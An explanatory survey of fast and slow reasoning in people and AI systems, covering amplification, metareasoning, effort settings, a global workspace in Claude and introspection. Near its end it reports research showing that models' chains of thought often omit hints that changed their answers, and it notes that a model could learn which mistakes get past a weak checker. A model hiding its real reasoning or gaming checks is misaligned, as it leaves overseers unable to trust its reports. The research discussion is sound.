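At first, a Hex-playing system needed slow reasoning to choose moves as well as 10,000 simulations could. After training, it needed only one pass. Whether a task requires slow reasoning therefore depends on how much training the system has had. The same is true of people, but a machine can practise far more. The chess transformer of Ruoss and colleagues already plays blitz at grandmaster level without searching, and GPT-6 Astra can solve many competition mathematics problems without written reasoning. After many rounds of training, a system's first answer might be better than anything human experts could work out in weeks, so a quick answer isn't necessarily a hunch.

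Some work will probably stay slow, because a network's fixed number of layers limits what it can do in one pass. More practice probably wouldn't get He and colleagues' 8-layer network from about 110 rotations to 10,000. The network could memorise the answers to particular long sequences, much as adults remember sums, but that wouldn't help with new ones. A better fast component also lets the slow one attempt harder problems, so a mature system could still do a lot of slow reasoning.

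### Amplifying human judgement

Games have a clear winner, but many important questions don't have an answer that a program can check. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a version of the loop for such questions, called iterated amplification, or iterated distillation and amplification. It replaces the tree search with a person who has AI assistants:

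1. A model learns to answer small questions that a person can answer unaided.
2. A person takes a larger question, splits it into small ones, gives these to copies of the model, and combines their answers.
3. Training teaches the model to give the combined answer directly.
4. The person uses the new model as an assistant for still larger questions.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes repeatedly training a model *M* to imitate Amp(*M*), which is a person answering questions with the help of *M*. If each question splits into ten smaller ones, six rounds produce a model that imitates a million (10⁶) small pieces of human work in one quick answer. No person could do all that work, but a person could judge each piece. The scheme is meant to exceed human ability while keeping human judgement throughout.

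OpenAI says amplification differs from Expert Iteration in its training signal. Expert Iteration strengthens a signal that already exists, such as winning, while amplification has to build one from the answers to smaller questions. Christiano and colleagues found that amplification could efficiently learn complex behaviours in algorithmic tasks. These tasks were a reasonable first test, but they have definite answers and split neatly into parts, so the result shows little about whether amplification would work on questions of policy or ethics.

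Errors could build up quickly. Suppose an answer is right only if all ten of its parts are right. A model that gets 99% of the smallest questions right would get 90% right one level up, 37% two levels up and 0.004% three levels up. The person could catch some errors by asking several copies the same question. If each copy is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 97% of the time. But copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes. In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano's list of possible fatal flaws includes errors that amplification makes worse and nobody can easily control.

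The same list includes abilities that are too large for a model to learn safely from a person and that nobody can safely break into parts. Klein's lieutenant could not explain why he ordered his crew out of the house. If ten people had each received one fact about the fire, perhaps none would have felt that anything was wrong. Christiano has proposed breaking tasks down anyway and accepting the loss of some abilities. How much ability is lost depends partly on whether Sotala is right that slow reasoning is mostly a chain of simple steps. Even if he is, some steps may need a lifetime of experience and a view of the whole situation.

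Distillation may also fail to preserve the person's judgement. A model can match Amp(*M*) on every training question and still answer differently on others. A commenter on Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) called making this step safe the hardest challenge of the approach. One proposed safeguard is for Amp(*M*) to inspect the model during training, but Amp(*M*) itself relies on that model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected more broadly in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* that solutions to one difficulty tended to make others worse, and that he could see no concrete version in which everything worked at once. The 2018 experiments were too simple to resolve this objection.

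### When nobody can tell which answer is better

All these loops need a reliable signal that the slow result is better than the fast one, which is easy to get in games. AlphaGo Zero's developers adopted a new version only after it had beaten the current one in a 400-game match. If two equally strong programs play such a match without draws, the new one will win at least 55% of the games by luck only about once in 40 matches. Even so, a loop can miss weaknesses that its games don't expose. KataGo also learned from self-play, with an exact record of who won, yet researchers who trained programs to play against it found strategies that beat it.

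With a weak checker, this loop can make the model worse. In the earlier example, the checker passed 5% of wrong answers, and only 17% of the answers it accepted were right, so most of the training would reinforce wrong answers. The model might also learn which kinds of mistake get past the checker and make more of them in the next round.

Saeed, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Reasoning in machine vision by learning fast and slow thinking* that reinforcement learning for reasoning has so far relied largely on subjects with rules for checking answers, such as mathematics. They wanted to outline tumours in medical scans, where many different outlines are nearly right and no simple rule can score them. Their fast module learned from labelled images to propose and judge outlines. A slow module then refined the proposals by making them compete, and they used its results to improve the fast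 module.

With only 8 to 16 labelled scans for each type of cancer, the refined outlines of prostate tumours beat the previous best method by 20.7 percentage points. The gain was 2.0 points for colon cancer, and there was no significant difference for kidney cancer. When checked against tissue samples, the system detected 91% of prostate cancer cases, compared with 88% for radiologists, and correctly cleared 66% of patients without the disease, compared with 45% for radiologists. The margins of error overlap only for the detection rates. A learned judge can therefore provide a useful signal, at least when it has some correct examples to learn from and researchers can later check its answers against tissue samples.

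Long-term political strategy has few such examples, and the results of a decision may take decades to appear. Developers could ask people to rate a model's arguments instead, but training would then favour arguments that people find convincing, including bad ones whose flaws they miss. More training would make the model faster and more fluent at producing such arguments. Human practice carries a similar risk. In Logan's theory, memory stores the answers people reach whether or not they are right, so someone who practises a bad method for years without feedback can become very fast at it.

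## Deciding when to think longer

Someone who has practised a bad method can get wrong answers quickly and feel sure of them. To catch these mistakes, they need a way to tell when to check a quick answer and when to stop checking. Psychologists and AI researchers call this metareasoning, which means reasoning about whether further thinking is worth the time and effort. A machine with a fast and a slow component has to make the same decision.

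### How people decide

The psychologist Valerie Thompson and her colleagues asked people to give the first answer that came to mind, rate how right it felt, and then reconsider it for as long as they liked. When an answer felt right, people spent little time reconsidering it and rarely changed it. Answers that came easily also tended to feel right, even when they were wrong. This helps explain why most people don't check the bat-and-ball answer of 10 cents.

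De Neys has studied another signal, conflict between possible answers. He and his colleagues compared the bat-and-ball problem with a version in which the bat costs $1, so 10 cents is correct. People who answered 10 cents to both were less confident about the original, which suggests that they noticed something wrong even though they didn't correct it. The doubt need not come from logic, since Kosourikhina and Handley also found signs of conflict in responses to invalid arguments.

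People may also notice a problem but not want to work on it. Wouter Kool, Matthew Botvinick and colleagues let people choose repeatedly between two decks of cards that set simple tasks. One deck made them switch between tasks more often, and most people came to prefer the other. People will accept more demanding mental work for more pay, so they seem to weigh the effort against the reward.

### The value of computation

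Russell and Wefald (1991), in *Principles of metareasoning*, put this weighing on a mathematical footing. In its simplest form, the value of computation is

*VOC* = (expected value of the best action after thinking) − (expected value of the best action now) − (cost of thinking).

Suppose action A is worth 10, and action B is worth either 0 or 16 with equal chance. B is worth 8 on average, so without further thought the best choice is A. If thinking reveals B's value, the reasoner can take B when it is worth 16 and A otherwise, for an average of 13. That is 3 more than choosing A without thinking, so thinking is worthwhile if it reduces the result by less than 3.

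Thinking has value here only because it might change the choice. If B were worth 0 or 8, the reasoner would choose A whatever it learned, so even a very small amount of thinking would be wasted. Uncertainty alone is therefore a poor reason to think longer.

The thinking also has to be reliable. Suppose the reasoner's conclusion about B is right with probability *q*. When it concludes that B is worth 16, B's expected value is 16*q*. At *q* = 0.8 that is 12.8, so the average result is 11.4, and thinking adds only 1.4 before subtracting anything for the time and computation it uses. Below *q* = 0.625, 16*q* is less than 10, so the reasoner should choose A whatever it concludes, and thinking adds nothing even if it uses no time or computation.

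*Learning to select computations* (2017) gives the general rule that a reasoner should keep computing until no further computation has positive value, then take the best action. Applying this rule exactly would mean considering every possible sequence of future thoughts, so Russell and Wefald simplified the problem. According to notes at CogSci Summaries, one of their assumptions was that the reasoner will act after one more step.

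This shortcut can stop the reasoner too early. Suppose B's value is the sum of two unknown parts, each equally likely to be 0 or 6, and checking one part takes one step. If the first part turns out to be 6, B's expected value rises only to 9, so A is still better and a single step looks useless. But if both parts are 6, which happens a quarter of the time, B is worth 12 and beats A by 2. The two steps together are therefore worth 0.5, but a reasoner that looks only one step ahead never takes the first.

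The same comparison applies to looking things up. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) uses it in the design of an AI agent that operates computer programs through their screens. The agent compares further reasoning with using a tool, gathering evidence or checking a result. If opening a file would settle what B is worth, opening it may take fewer resources than reasoning about B for longer.

### Biases as savings

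If thinking uses time and effort needed elsewhere, the best strategy will leave some mistakes uncorrected. The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths built a theory of the mind, resource rationality, on this idea. They ask which strategy gives the best results after accounting for the time and effort it takes, and argue that some well-known biases come from strategies of this kind.

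Their explanation of anchoring is a good example. Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to stay too close to an initial number. Suppose someone's first guess is off by 100 and each round of adjustment halves the error. The first round reduces the error by 50, the second by 25, the third by 12.5 and the fourth by 6.25. If a round is worth the effort only when it reduces the error by at least 5, the person should stop there, because a fifth would reduce it by only about 3. Their estimate will still be off by 6.25, always on the side of the first guess. This would look like a bias to a psychologist, but removing it would take more effort than the added accuracy is worth.

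A theorist can excuse almost any mistake by assuming that avoiding it would have taken too much time or effort, so the theory needs predictions about what happens when the tradeoff between time and accuracy changes. In 2018 Lieder, Griffiths and two colleagues separately varied the penalties for taking time and for making errors. As they had predicted, people adjusted their estimates less when the penalty for time was high and more when the penalty for errors was high. This is decent evidence for the theory's account of anchoring, though other biases need their own tests.

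In the anchoring example, dividing the penalty for each round of computation by a thousand would reduce it to 0.005. A reasoner should then do 14 rounds instead of 4, which would leave an error of about 0.006. If a human bias comes only from saving effort, a superintelligence with abundant computation might hardly show it.

There are two reasons to be careful about this inference. First, the rounds in the example always move towards the truth. A person who uses the wrong rule, or starts from a false belief, may gain nothing from more rounds. Second, thinking longer delays the answer and uses computation that the reasoner could have used for something else. A system with a million times more computation may also have many more uses for it. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* reports that more reasoning can make the strongest current models less sensitive to how a choice is presented, but that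 in one setting GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much to run at low reasoning effort as at minimal effort, and over 100 times as much at medium effort.

### Controllers and routers

Some engineers build the decision to think longer as a separate part. SOFAI, short for "Slow and Fast AI", has a set of fast solvers that learn from experience, a set of slow solvers that reason explicitly, and a controller that chooses between them. Yan, Fabiano and Abate (2026), in *Dual Process Motion Planning*, describe how it works:

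1. A new problem automatically triggers the fast solvers, which propose answers and estimate their confidence in them.
2. The controller makes a quick check of whether the expected quality of a proposed answer is high enough for the task, given the available resources.
3. If the answer fails this check, the controller compares the expected improvement from a slow solver with its extra cost, and starts the slow solver only if the improvement is worth it.
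4. The slow solver's successful answers can become training examples for the fast solvers.

The third step is close to Russell and Wefald's formula. The overall design also resembles the default-interventionist account of human reasoning.

Yan and colleagues built a version that plans paths for robots. A neural network proposes a path, and a program checks whether it reaches the goal without a collision. If the path fails and there is enough time, a slow planner takes over. This check is simple and reliable, so the controller hardly needs to estimate confidence. Most questions have no such check, and a controller that relies on confidence can accept a wrong answer, as a person might when the answer feels right.

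A system can also choose between styles of reasoning. Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, trained one version of a language model to prefer intuitive answers and another to prefer step-by-step answers. With one training method, the step-by-step version of Llama 3 scored 90% on a set of addition and subtraction problems, compared with 81% for the intuitive version. On StrategyQA, a set of questions that need commonsense knowledge, the intuitive version was ahead by 68% to 61%. The researchers then combined the two versions by choosing, for each question, the answer with the lower score on

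*R* = *wH* + (1 − *w*)*σ*²,

where *H* measures how uncertain the model was on average about its next token, *σ*² measures how much this uncertainty varied over the answer, both relative to the other version, and *w* sets the weight of each. The combination did better on nearly all the tests. It doesn't save any thinking, however, because both versions have to answer before the scores can be compared.

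GPT-5 introduced a router to OpenAI's products in 2025. According to *Exstill* (2026), the router sends each request to either a fast model or a deeper reasoning model, depending on the request's complexity and the tools it needs. A router saves more computation than SOFAI's controller when it sends a hard question straight to the slow model. But it must decide before either model answers, so it could misjudge a question that looks easy but isn't, as people do with the bat-and-ball problem.

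A reasoning model can also decide how long to think as it goes. Each new token in its chain of thought either continues the reasoning or is a marker that ends it, and training determines how likely the marker is. Users can usually influence the length with an effort setting. Laurent (2026) reports in *Reasoning Tokens and Thinking Budgets* that Anthropic is replacing a fixed token budget with an adaptive effort setting on its newest models.

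*Exstill* reports that raising the effort setting of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 increased its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, using about 2.5 times as many tokens. That is one more right answer for every 11 questions. By Russell and Wefald's formula, the higher setting is worth using if a right answer is worth more than about 11 times the cost of the extra tokens per question.

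### Too much thinking and too little

Reasoning models often keep thinking after they could have stopped. In *Reasoning Theater*, the AI company Goodfire used probes, small programs that read information from a network's internal activity, to find when a model had settled on its answer. Stopping the chain of thought at that point saved up to 68% of the tokens with little loss of accuracy. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports that making a small reasoning model less likely to write words such as "wait" and "hmm" shortened its answers by about 1,000 tokens, again with little loss of accuracy.

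The highest effort settings can also be poor value. In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), reasoning made up 76.7% of GPT-5.5's cost on a set of difficult science questions at high effort, and 85.5% at the next higher setting. If the rest of the cost stayed the same, the model did about 80% more reasoning. The paper concludes that such increases often bring only small gains in accuracy.

Several short attempts can be better than one long one when a program can check them. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) compared the two approaches on formal mathematical proofs. With a full chain of thought, a model proved 34.8% of the theorems in one collection, using about 744,000 tokens. When it skipped the chain of thought and made several attempts at each theorem, it proved 36.4% with about 190,000 tokens. The result depends on the checker, because without one somebody would have to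 find the correct proof among the attempts.

Thinking sometimes makes the answer worse. People are worse at recognising a face after they have described it in words, and *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2025) found that a chain of thought can lower models' performance on tasks of this kind.

There is also evidence that models sometimes think too little. In a study by Shojaee and colleagues, models wrote shorter chains of thought on the hardest puzzles. Stopping early could be sensible if more thinking had no chance of helping, but more thinking clearly did help on some slightly easier puzzles. A well-run system would think longest about problems that are neither trivial nor hopeless. *Exstill* cites work by Snell and colleagues in which well-allocated reasoning let a small model outperform one 14 times its size, but only on problems the small model could already partly solve.

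Models can also distribute their effort inconsistently. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* covers a study in which researchers trained models to think about as long on a combined problem as on its parts together. The training also improved aspects of the models' reasoning that it did not directly target. The benchmark started from only 40 tasks, and the researchers tested no proprietary models.

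### Reasoning length and human response times

The length of models' reasoning follows human response times quite closely, which is surprising if models are so wasteful. In 2025 Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave people and reasoning models the same problems, of seven types. They measured people's response times and counted the tokens in the models' chains of thought. MIT News reports in *The cost of thinking* that arithmetic took the least effort for both, and puzzles with coloured grids from the ARC test took the most.

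Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report a correlation of 0.97 between DeepSeek-R1's average token counts and people's average response times across the seven types of problem. This is less impressive than it looks, because it rests on seven averages for very different tasks. Among problems of the same type, the correlation averaged 0.57, so within a type the length of the model's reasoning accounts for about a third of the variation in people's times (0.57² ≈ 0.32).

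Some of this match could come from the length of the problems, since longer ones take people more time to read. Arthur (2026) controlled for length in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*. He gave 120 people 160 items, each with the beginning and end of a short story and two explanations of what happened in between, and asked them to choose the better explanation. The length-controlled correlations for seven reasoning models ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, reached 0.20 when he asked it to think step by step, and the difference between it and DeepSeek-R1 was too small to be reliable. Training to reason may therefore not be the main cause of the match.

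Hu and Wang found that the correlation between how much a model writes and how long people take on the same problems depends on training in some way. They cite an earlier experiment in which models learned to copy the written reasoning of stronger models. The copies also wrote long chains of thought, but their average correlation with human times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the originals. In Hu and Wang's own experiment, changing the effort setting of two OpenAI models had little effect on how much they wrote and almost none on the correlation. They conclude that the setting acts mainly as an upper limit, while training determines how the models divide their effort among problems. Their statistical tests support this conclusion only weakly, and other models may respond more strongly to such settings, as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash seems to.

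The correlation doesn't show that people and models decide to think longer in the same way, or that the models decide at all. A person and a model that both work through a problem step by step will both take longer when it has more steps. Schoolbook multiplication, for example, takes more steps for longer numbers, although it involves no decision about whether to continue.

Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem and found a difference that the correlation does not show. On the ARC puzzles, people spent about 27% longer on successful attempts than on failed ones, while models' failed attempts tended to be longer. People seem to give up on some puzzles early, whereas models keep writing. The differences were in the same direction for intuitive reasoning. For problems about relations between objects, the pattern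 depended on how he fitted the data, and each model made only five to eight mistakes.

Wang's data included only one attempt per model at each problem, so he compared models that succeeded with models that failed, not repeated attempts by the same model. We also can't tell from this comparison who stops at the better time. Giving up early saves effort when a person would never have solved the puzzle, but some people who gave up might have solved it with a few more minutes.

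### Whether every limited reasoner needs to decide

The best argument that a superintelligence would also decide when to think longer is that any reasoner, however capable, has finite time and computation, and some problems benefit more from extra thought than others. Suppose it has 1,000 steps for 100 questions, of which 90 take one step each and 10 take 80. If it gives every question 10 steps, it answers only the 90 easy ones. If it stops working on each question as soon as it has an answer, it answers all 100 in 890 steps. To do this, it has to recognise when it has finished a question, but it doesn't have to know in advance which questions are hard.

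The argument is weaker when the questions are all alike. If every question took 10 steps, a fixed allowance of 10 steps would be ideal. The chess transformer of Ruoss and colleagues also plays very well with a fixed allowance for each legal move, but a fixed allowance is an unlikely choice for a system that must answer everything from simple arithmetic to open scientific questions.

Deciding how long to think also takes computation. In the example with actions A and B, thinking brings a net gain of 2 after subtracting 1 for the thinking itself. If deciding whether to think uses up another 2, the gain disappears. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) argues that perfect metareasoning will often do worse than none for this reason, although some metareasoning can do better than either. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (2021) studies how to divide effort between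 planning how to solve a problem and solving it.

A reasoner can avoid most of the work of deciding whether to think longer by settling the question in advance. Furcy (1999) notes, in a summary of a book by Russell and Wefald, that they stressed compilation, which turns slow reasoning into a ready-made rule. Training can do this for a language model, which may learn that certain kinds of problem need long chains of thought without ever calculating how much a long chain would help. The race between counting and remembering in Logan's theory of practice also requires no decision about whether to think longer.

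A limited reasoner with varied problems needs to think longer about some than about others, but it doesn't need a separate controller to decide which. More computation wouldn't remove this need, since even a vastly faster chess program would still have to choose which moves to spend more time on. This is a reason to expect that a superintelligence would vary how long it thinks, as people do, but it leaves open whether the machine would have a controller or anything like a feeling of rightness.

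## The shared workspace and reports on one's own reasoning

People need some knowledge of their own thoughts to decide whether to keep thinking. Someone multiplying 17 by 24 can tell you that they have reached 240 and still have 7 × 24 to do, but they can't tell you how they recognise a friend's face. Global workspace theory is an influential explanation of this difference, and since July 2026 there has been evidence that a language model contains something similar.

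### Global workspace theory

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. He pictured the brain as a collection of specialised processors for jobs such as vision, language and movement. They work quickly, in parallel and largely independently. Their results compete for a place in a shared workspace, which broadcasts the winning content to all the processors. Those that produce speech receive the broadcast, so people can report whatever is in the workspace.

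Suppose someone at a party hears their own name in a conversation across the room. Their brain had been processing that conversation without their noticing. Once the name enters the shared workspace ahead of competing information, they can turn towards the speaker, remember an argument they had last week, wonder what is being said, and tell a friend about it.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop a version of the theory based on neurons with long-range connections. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they describe two signs of the workspace in people. The first is ignition, which happens about a quarter of a second after a person sees something clearly enough to notice it. Activity suddenly spreads through much of the brain and sustains itself, whereas the activity from a fainter image soon dies away. An image at the threshold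 sometimes triggers ignition and sometimes doesn't, with few responses in between. The second sign is a bottleneck that limits the workspace to one thing at a time. People counting passes in a ball game, for example, can miss a person in a gorilla suit. This bottleneck could explain why Type 2 processing is serial.

For Dehaene and Naccache, being conscious of something just means that it has entered the workspace. Many philosophers think this leaves out subjective experience. Even if it does, the theory can still be right about how information becomes available for reasoning and speech.

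### One cycle of LIDA

LIDA (Learning Intelligent Decision Agent) is a software architecture that the computer scientist Stan Franklin and his colleagues built on Baars's theory. According to *The Timing of the Cognitive Cycle*, every autonomous agent has to keep answering the question "What shall I do next?". LIDA answers it by repeating a cycle, which *Embodied Intelligence* divides into three phases. Suppose LIDA is driving a car when a ball rolls into the road:

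1. In the understanding phase, the sensors detect the ball, and LIDA adds it to its model of the current situation, which already includes the car's speed and the next turning.
2. In the attention phase, small programs called attention codelets look for things that matter and bring them to the global workspace. One brings the ball and another brings the turning. The two compete, and the ball wins.
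3. In the action and learning phase, LIDA broadcasts the ball to its other modules. An action selection mechanism chooses to brake, and the modules can learn from the broadcast.

*Embodied Intelligence* says a cycle in people takes 200 to 500 milliseconds. At that rate, a mathematics problem that takes 20 minutes would need between 2,400 and 6,000 cycles in a row, or more if they overlap, as LIDA's can. This fits Sotala's view that slow reasoning is mostly a chain of fast steps.

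LIDA shows that the theory is precise enough to program, but it doesn't show whether a machine would develop a workspace by itself, because LIDA's designers built one in.

### Looking for a workspace in a language model

Ordinary language models are not built with a workspace, but in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for one, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. People can report what is in their workspace, so the team searched for internal representations that the model was ready to put into words.

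At each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, *h*, which every layer reads and updates. The researchers calculated how a small change to *h* at a given layer would alter *h* at the final layer, both at that token and at later ones. They then averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer) / ∂*h*(given layer).

Combining *J* with the model's method of turning its final state into words gives a direction in *h* for each token in the vocabulary. Moving *h* in the "spider" direction makes the model more likely to output "spider", now or later. The averaging removes effects specific to one prompt and leaves a general tendency to output the word. The team calls this tool the Jacobian lens, and uses "J-space" for the part of the model's activity that a small number of these directions can describe.

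The method picks out directions that affect the model's output, so they were bound to have some connection with its reports. When the team asked the model to think of a sport and name it, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered soccer. Replacing the "Soccer" direction with "Rugby" changed the answer to rugby. The team also split the model's representations of various concepts into the part inside the J-space, which held 6% to 7% of the variation, and everything else. Swapping the J-space part brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the team swapped the rest.

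The model also used the J-space to reason silently, which was less predictable. When asked to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, the model copied the sentence correctly, and "nine" and then "seven" appeared in the J-space. In another test, the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared inside the model, though it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Swaps like this redirected the answer in 70% of 50 two-step questions.

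Swapping the animals took effect in earlier layers than swapping the numbers, so the model seems to have used the animal to find the number, rather than the "spider" direction already containing a bit of "8". One swap could also affect many different questions. For example, replacing France with China changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. These wider swaps were less reliable, working in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. Most failures involved concepts that had hardly shown up in the lens to begin with.

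### Automatic and flexible processing

The researchers also gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model could therefore use information about the language automatically, whatever the J-space contained.

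Similarly, the model can break lines of text at about the right width without any character count appearing in the J-space. When someone asks for the number of characters, the count does appear, and changing it changes the answer. People, too, usually breathe without noticing but can turn their attention to their breathing.

The researchers then removed the ten most active J-space directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to output. The strongest version of this removal reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero, but the model could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about facts. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the written steps stored results that the J-space would otherwise have held.

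Selective disruption like this is also part of the evidence that people have two types of processing. The written mathematics makes it harder to argue that the treatment simply ruins difficult tasks, because the problems were the same. However, these experiments don't include a model that has lost its automatic abilities but can still reason flexibly. Such a model may be impossible if flexible reasoning depends on those abilities.

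All of this happens within single forward passes, so a model's fast component seems to have its own division between automatic work and something closer to Type 2 processing. This may partly explain why GPT-6 Astra can solve competition problems without writing anything down.

### How far the resemblance goes

Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that Claude has everything the theory ascribes to the brain, and they take no position on whether it has experiences. The two workspaces differ in several ways:

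| Feature | Human brain, according to the theory | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | One content at a time | About 25 word directions, but only about six unrelated words from a list |
| Entry | Sudden and competitive | Sharp for ambiguous words, but with unclear competition |
| Broadcast | Loops between brain regions | Forward to later layers and later tokens |
| Specialised modules | Many | Not shown |
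| Activity without input | Continuous | Largely absent |

The capacity of the J-space seems closer to the human limit than the figure of 25 suggests. When the model read a list of animals, nearly all of them soon appeared in the J-space, including ones it had not reached yet. A few colour words then pushed most of them out. The J-space was probably holding the topic "animals" rather than dozens of separate items. A future machine, however, might have several streams of attention at once.

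To test how content enters the workspace, the researchers blended two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit [blend]." Early layers represented the two countries in proportion to their shares of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the network, the representation was usually close to one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache, who had asked for a test of ignition, consider this a step towards such a test.

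They also proposed a test based on human conditioning experiments. If a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river", the model has to keep "violin" available through whatever comes between to predict the ending. In preliminary results, disrupting the J-space harmed the prediction only when there was a gap between the two words.

Anthropic also published replies from other researchers, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study AI consciousness, separate three claims that readers might confuse:

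- Some representations in the model are available for report and reasoning.
- These representations form a single stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and what it affects.
- The stream coordinates specialised modules, as global workspace theory says.

Butlin and colleagues find the evidence for the first claim strong. They see signs of the second but aren't convinced. One set of representations might serve arithmetic and another creative writing, with little connection between them, and the lens would still find both because it detects anything that influences later words. The study doesn't establish the third claim.

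Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, tried to repeat the work on the openly available model Qwen 3.6 27B. Swapping words had a weak effect on what the model reported, and instructions to hold a concept in mind had a moderate one. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because the model was weaker or because his team made mistakes. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step. He suspects his questions were too easy because they used pairs, such as France and Paris, that are closely linked inside the model. He is still persuaded that models keep intermediate results in some such space, but offers no strong opinion on whether it is a global workspace.

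The most useful version of the finding for thinking about a superintelligence is the modest one, that training produced a small store of reusable results in a network whose designers had not planned one. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that any system may develop such a store if it has to chain steps together and reuse earlier results. That is plausible, but people and Claude are not independent cases, because Claude learned from human writing, in which people report the contents of their own workspaces. A system trained on something other than human writing would be a better test.

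### What people say about their reasons

If workspace theory is right, people can report what has reached the workspace but not the processing that put it there. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often don't notice this limit. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. The shoppers said they had chosen based on quality. Nobody mentioned position, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

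Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with common-sense theories about what usually causes such behaviour. For example, shoppers generally choose stockings for their quality, so to a shopper, quality seems like the reason for their own choice. Psychologists call a sincere but invented explanation a confabulation.

Studies of split-brain patients provide striking examples of people giving wrong reasons for their own choices. Surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of these patients' brains to treat epilepsy. In an experiment by Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux, the left half of a patient's brain, which controlled his speech, saw a chicken's claw, and the right half saw a snowy scene. He then picked related pictures, a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. The shovel went with the snow, but the speaking half had not seen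 the snow. When asked why he chose those pictures, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

Healthy people can do this too. In a 2005 study of "choice blindness", Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. People didn't notice most of the swaps, and readily gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

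People's accounts of their thinking still have some value. Dehaene and Naccache accept that introspection is real but largely limited to slow, serial computation. The shoppers had no intermediate steps to describe, but a person who describes how they multiplied 17 by 24 is probably right, because each intermediate result was in their workspace.

### What models say about theirs

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum, and another computed its last digit, 5, from 6 + 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens.

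This is much like what Nisbett and Wilson found in people. The model had learned from its training text how people explain addition, and it gave the usual explanation. It had presumably learned its actual method without any text describing it. The explanation describes a correct way to add the numbers, so nobody could have discovered that the model used a different method without looking inside the network.

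Gurnee and colleagues ran an experiment similar to those on choice blindness. They found out which of two outcomes Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, and then started its answer with the other one. In 88% of cases, the model then argued for the option it had not preferred. Yet the word "BUT" was unusually active in its J-space right after the false choice, so something in the model registered a conflict that its answer left out. A language model continues text, so it may argue for a choice without "believing" that it made it.

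Models can sometimes report their internal states correctly. The same team told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activity, and activated a single direction, such as the one for "lightning", while it read the question. The model named the planted concept in most trials. It seems to have opened its answer with a stock claim to have detected a thought, so the experiment is better evidence that the model can name a thought than that it can notice one. When nothing was planted, the model's most likely answer was "elephant", and the researchers found that "elephant" had been active while it read the question, so an answer that looked like a random guess may have been a correct report.

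There are also signs of self-monitoring. When the team asked the model not to think about something, the thought usually appeared anyway, and the word "damn" also appeared in 82% of trials. The figure was 30% before the model was trained to be an assistant. The word could be a crude error signal, of the kind a system would need to decide when to check its work. The researchers caution that the instruction itself might produce the word, even when the model succeeds in avoiding the thought.

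### Chains of thought as evidence

A reasoning model's chain of thought ought to be more reliable than an explanation given afterwards. It is faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested faithfulness by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

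Both models are old, and the figures may not hold for newer ones, but the reason for the omissions probably does. A model doesn't need written steps to follow a hint, just as the shoppers didn't need to think about position to be influenced by it. In the rotation task of He and colleagues, by contrast, the small networks needed their written steps to follow long sequences. A model's account of its reasoning, like a person's, is most trustworthy when the task is too long to do without working through the steps.

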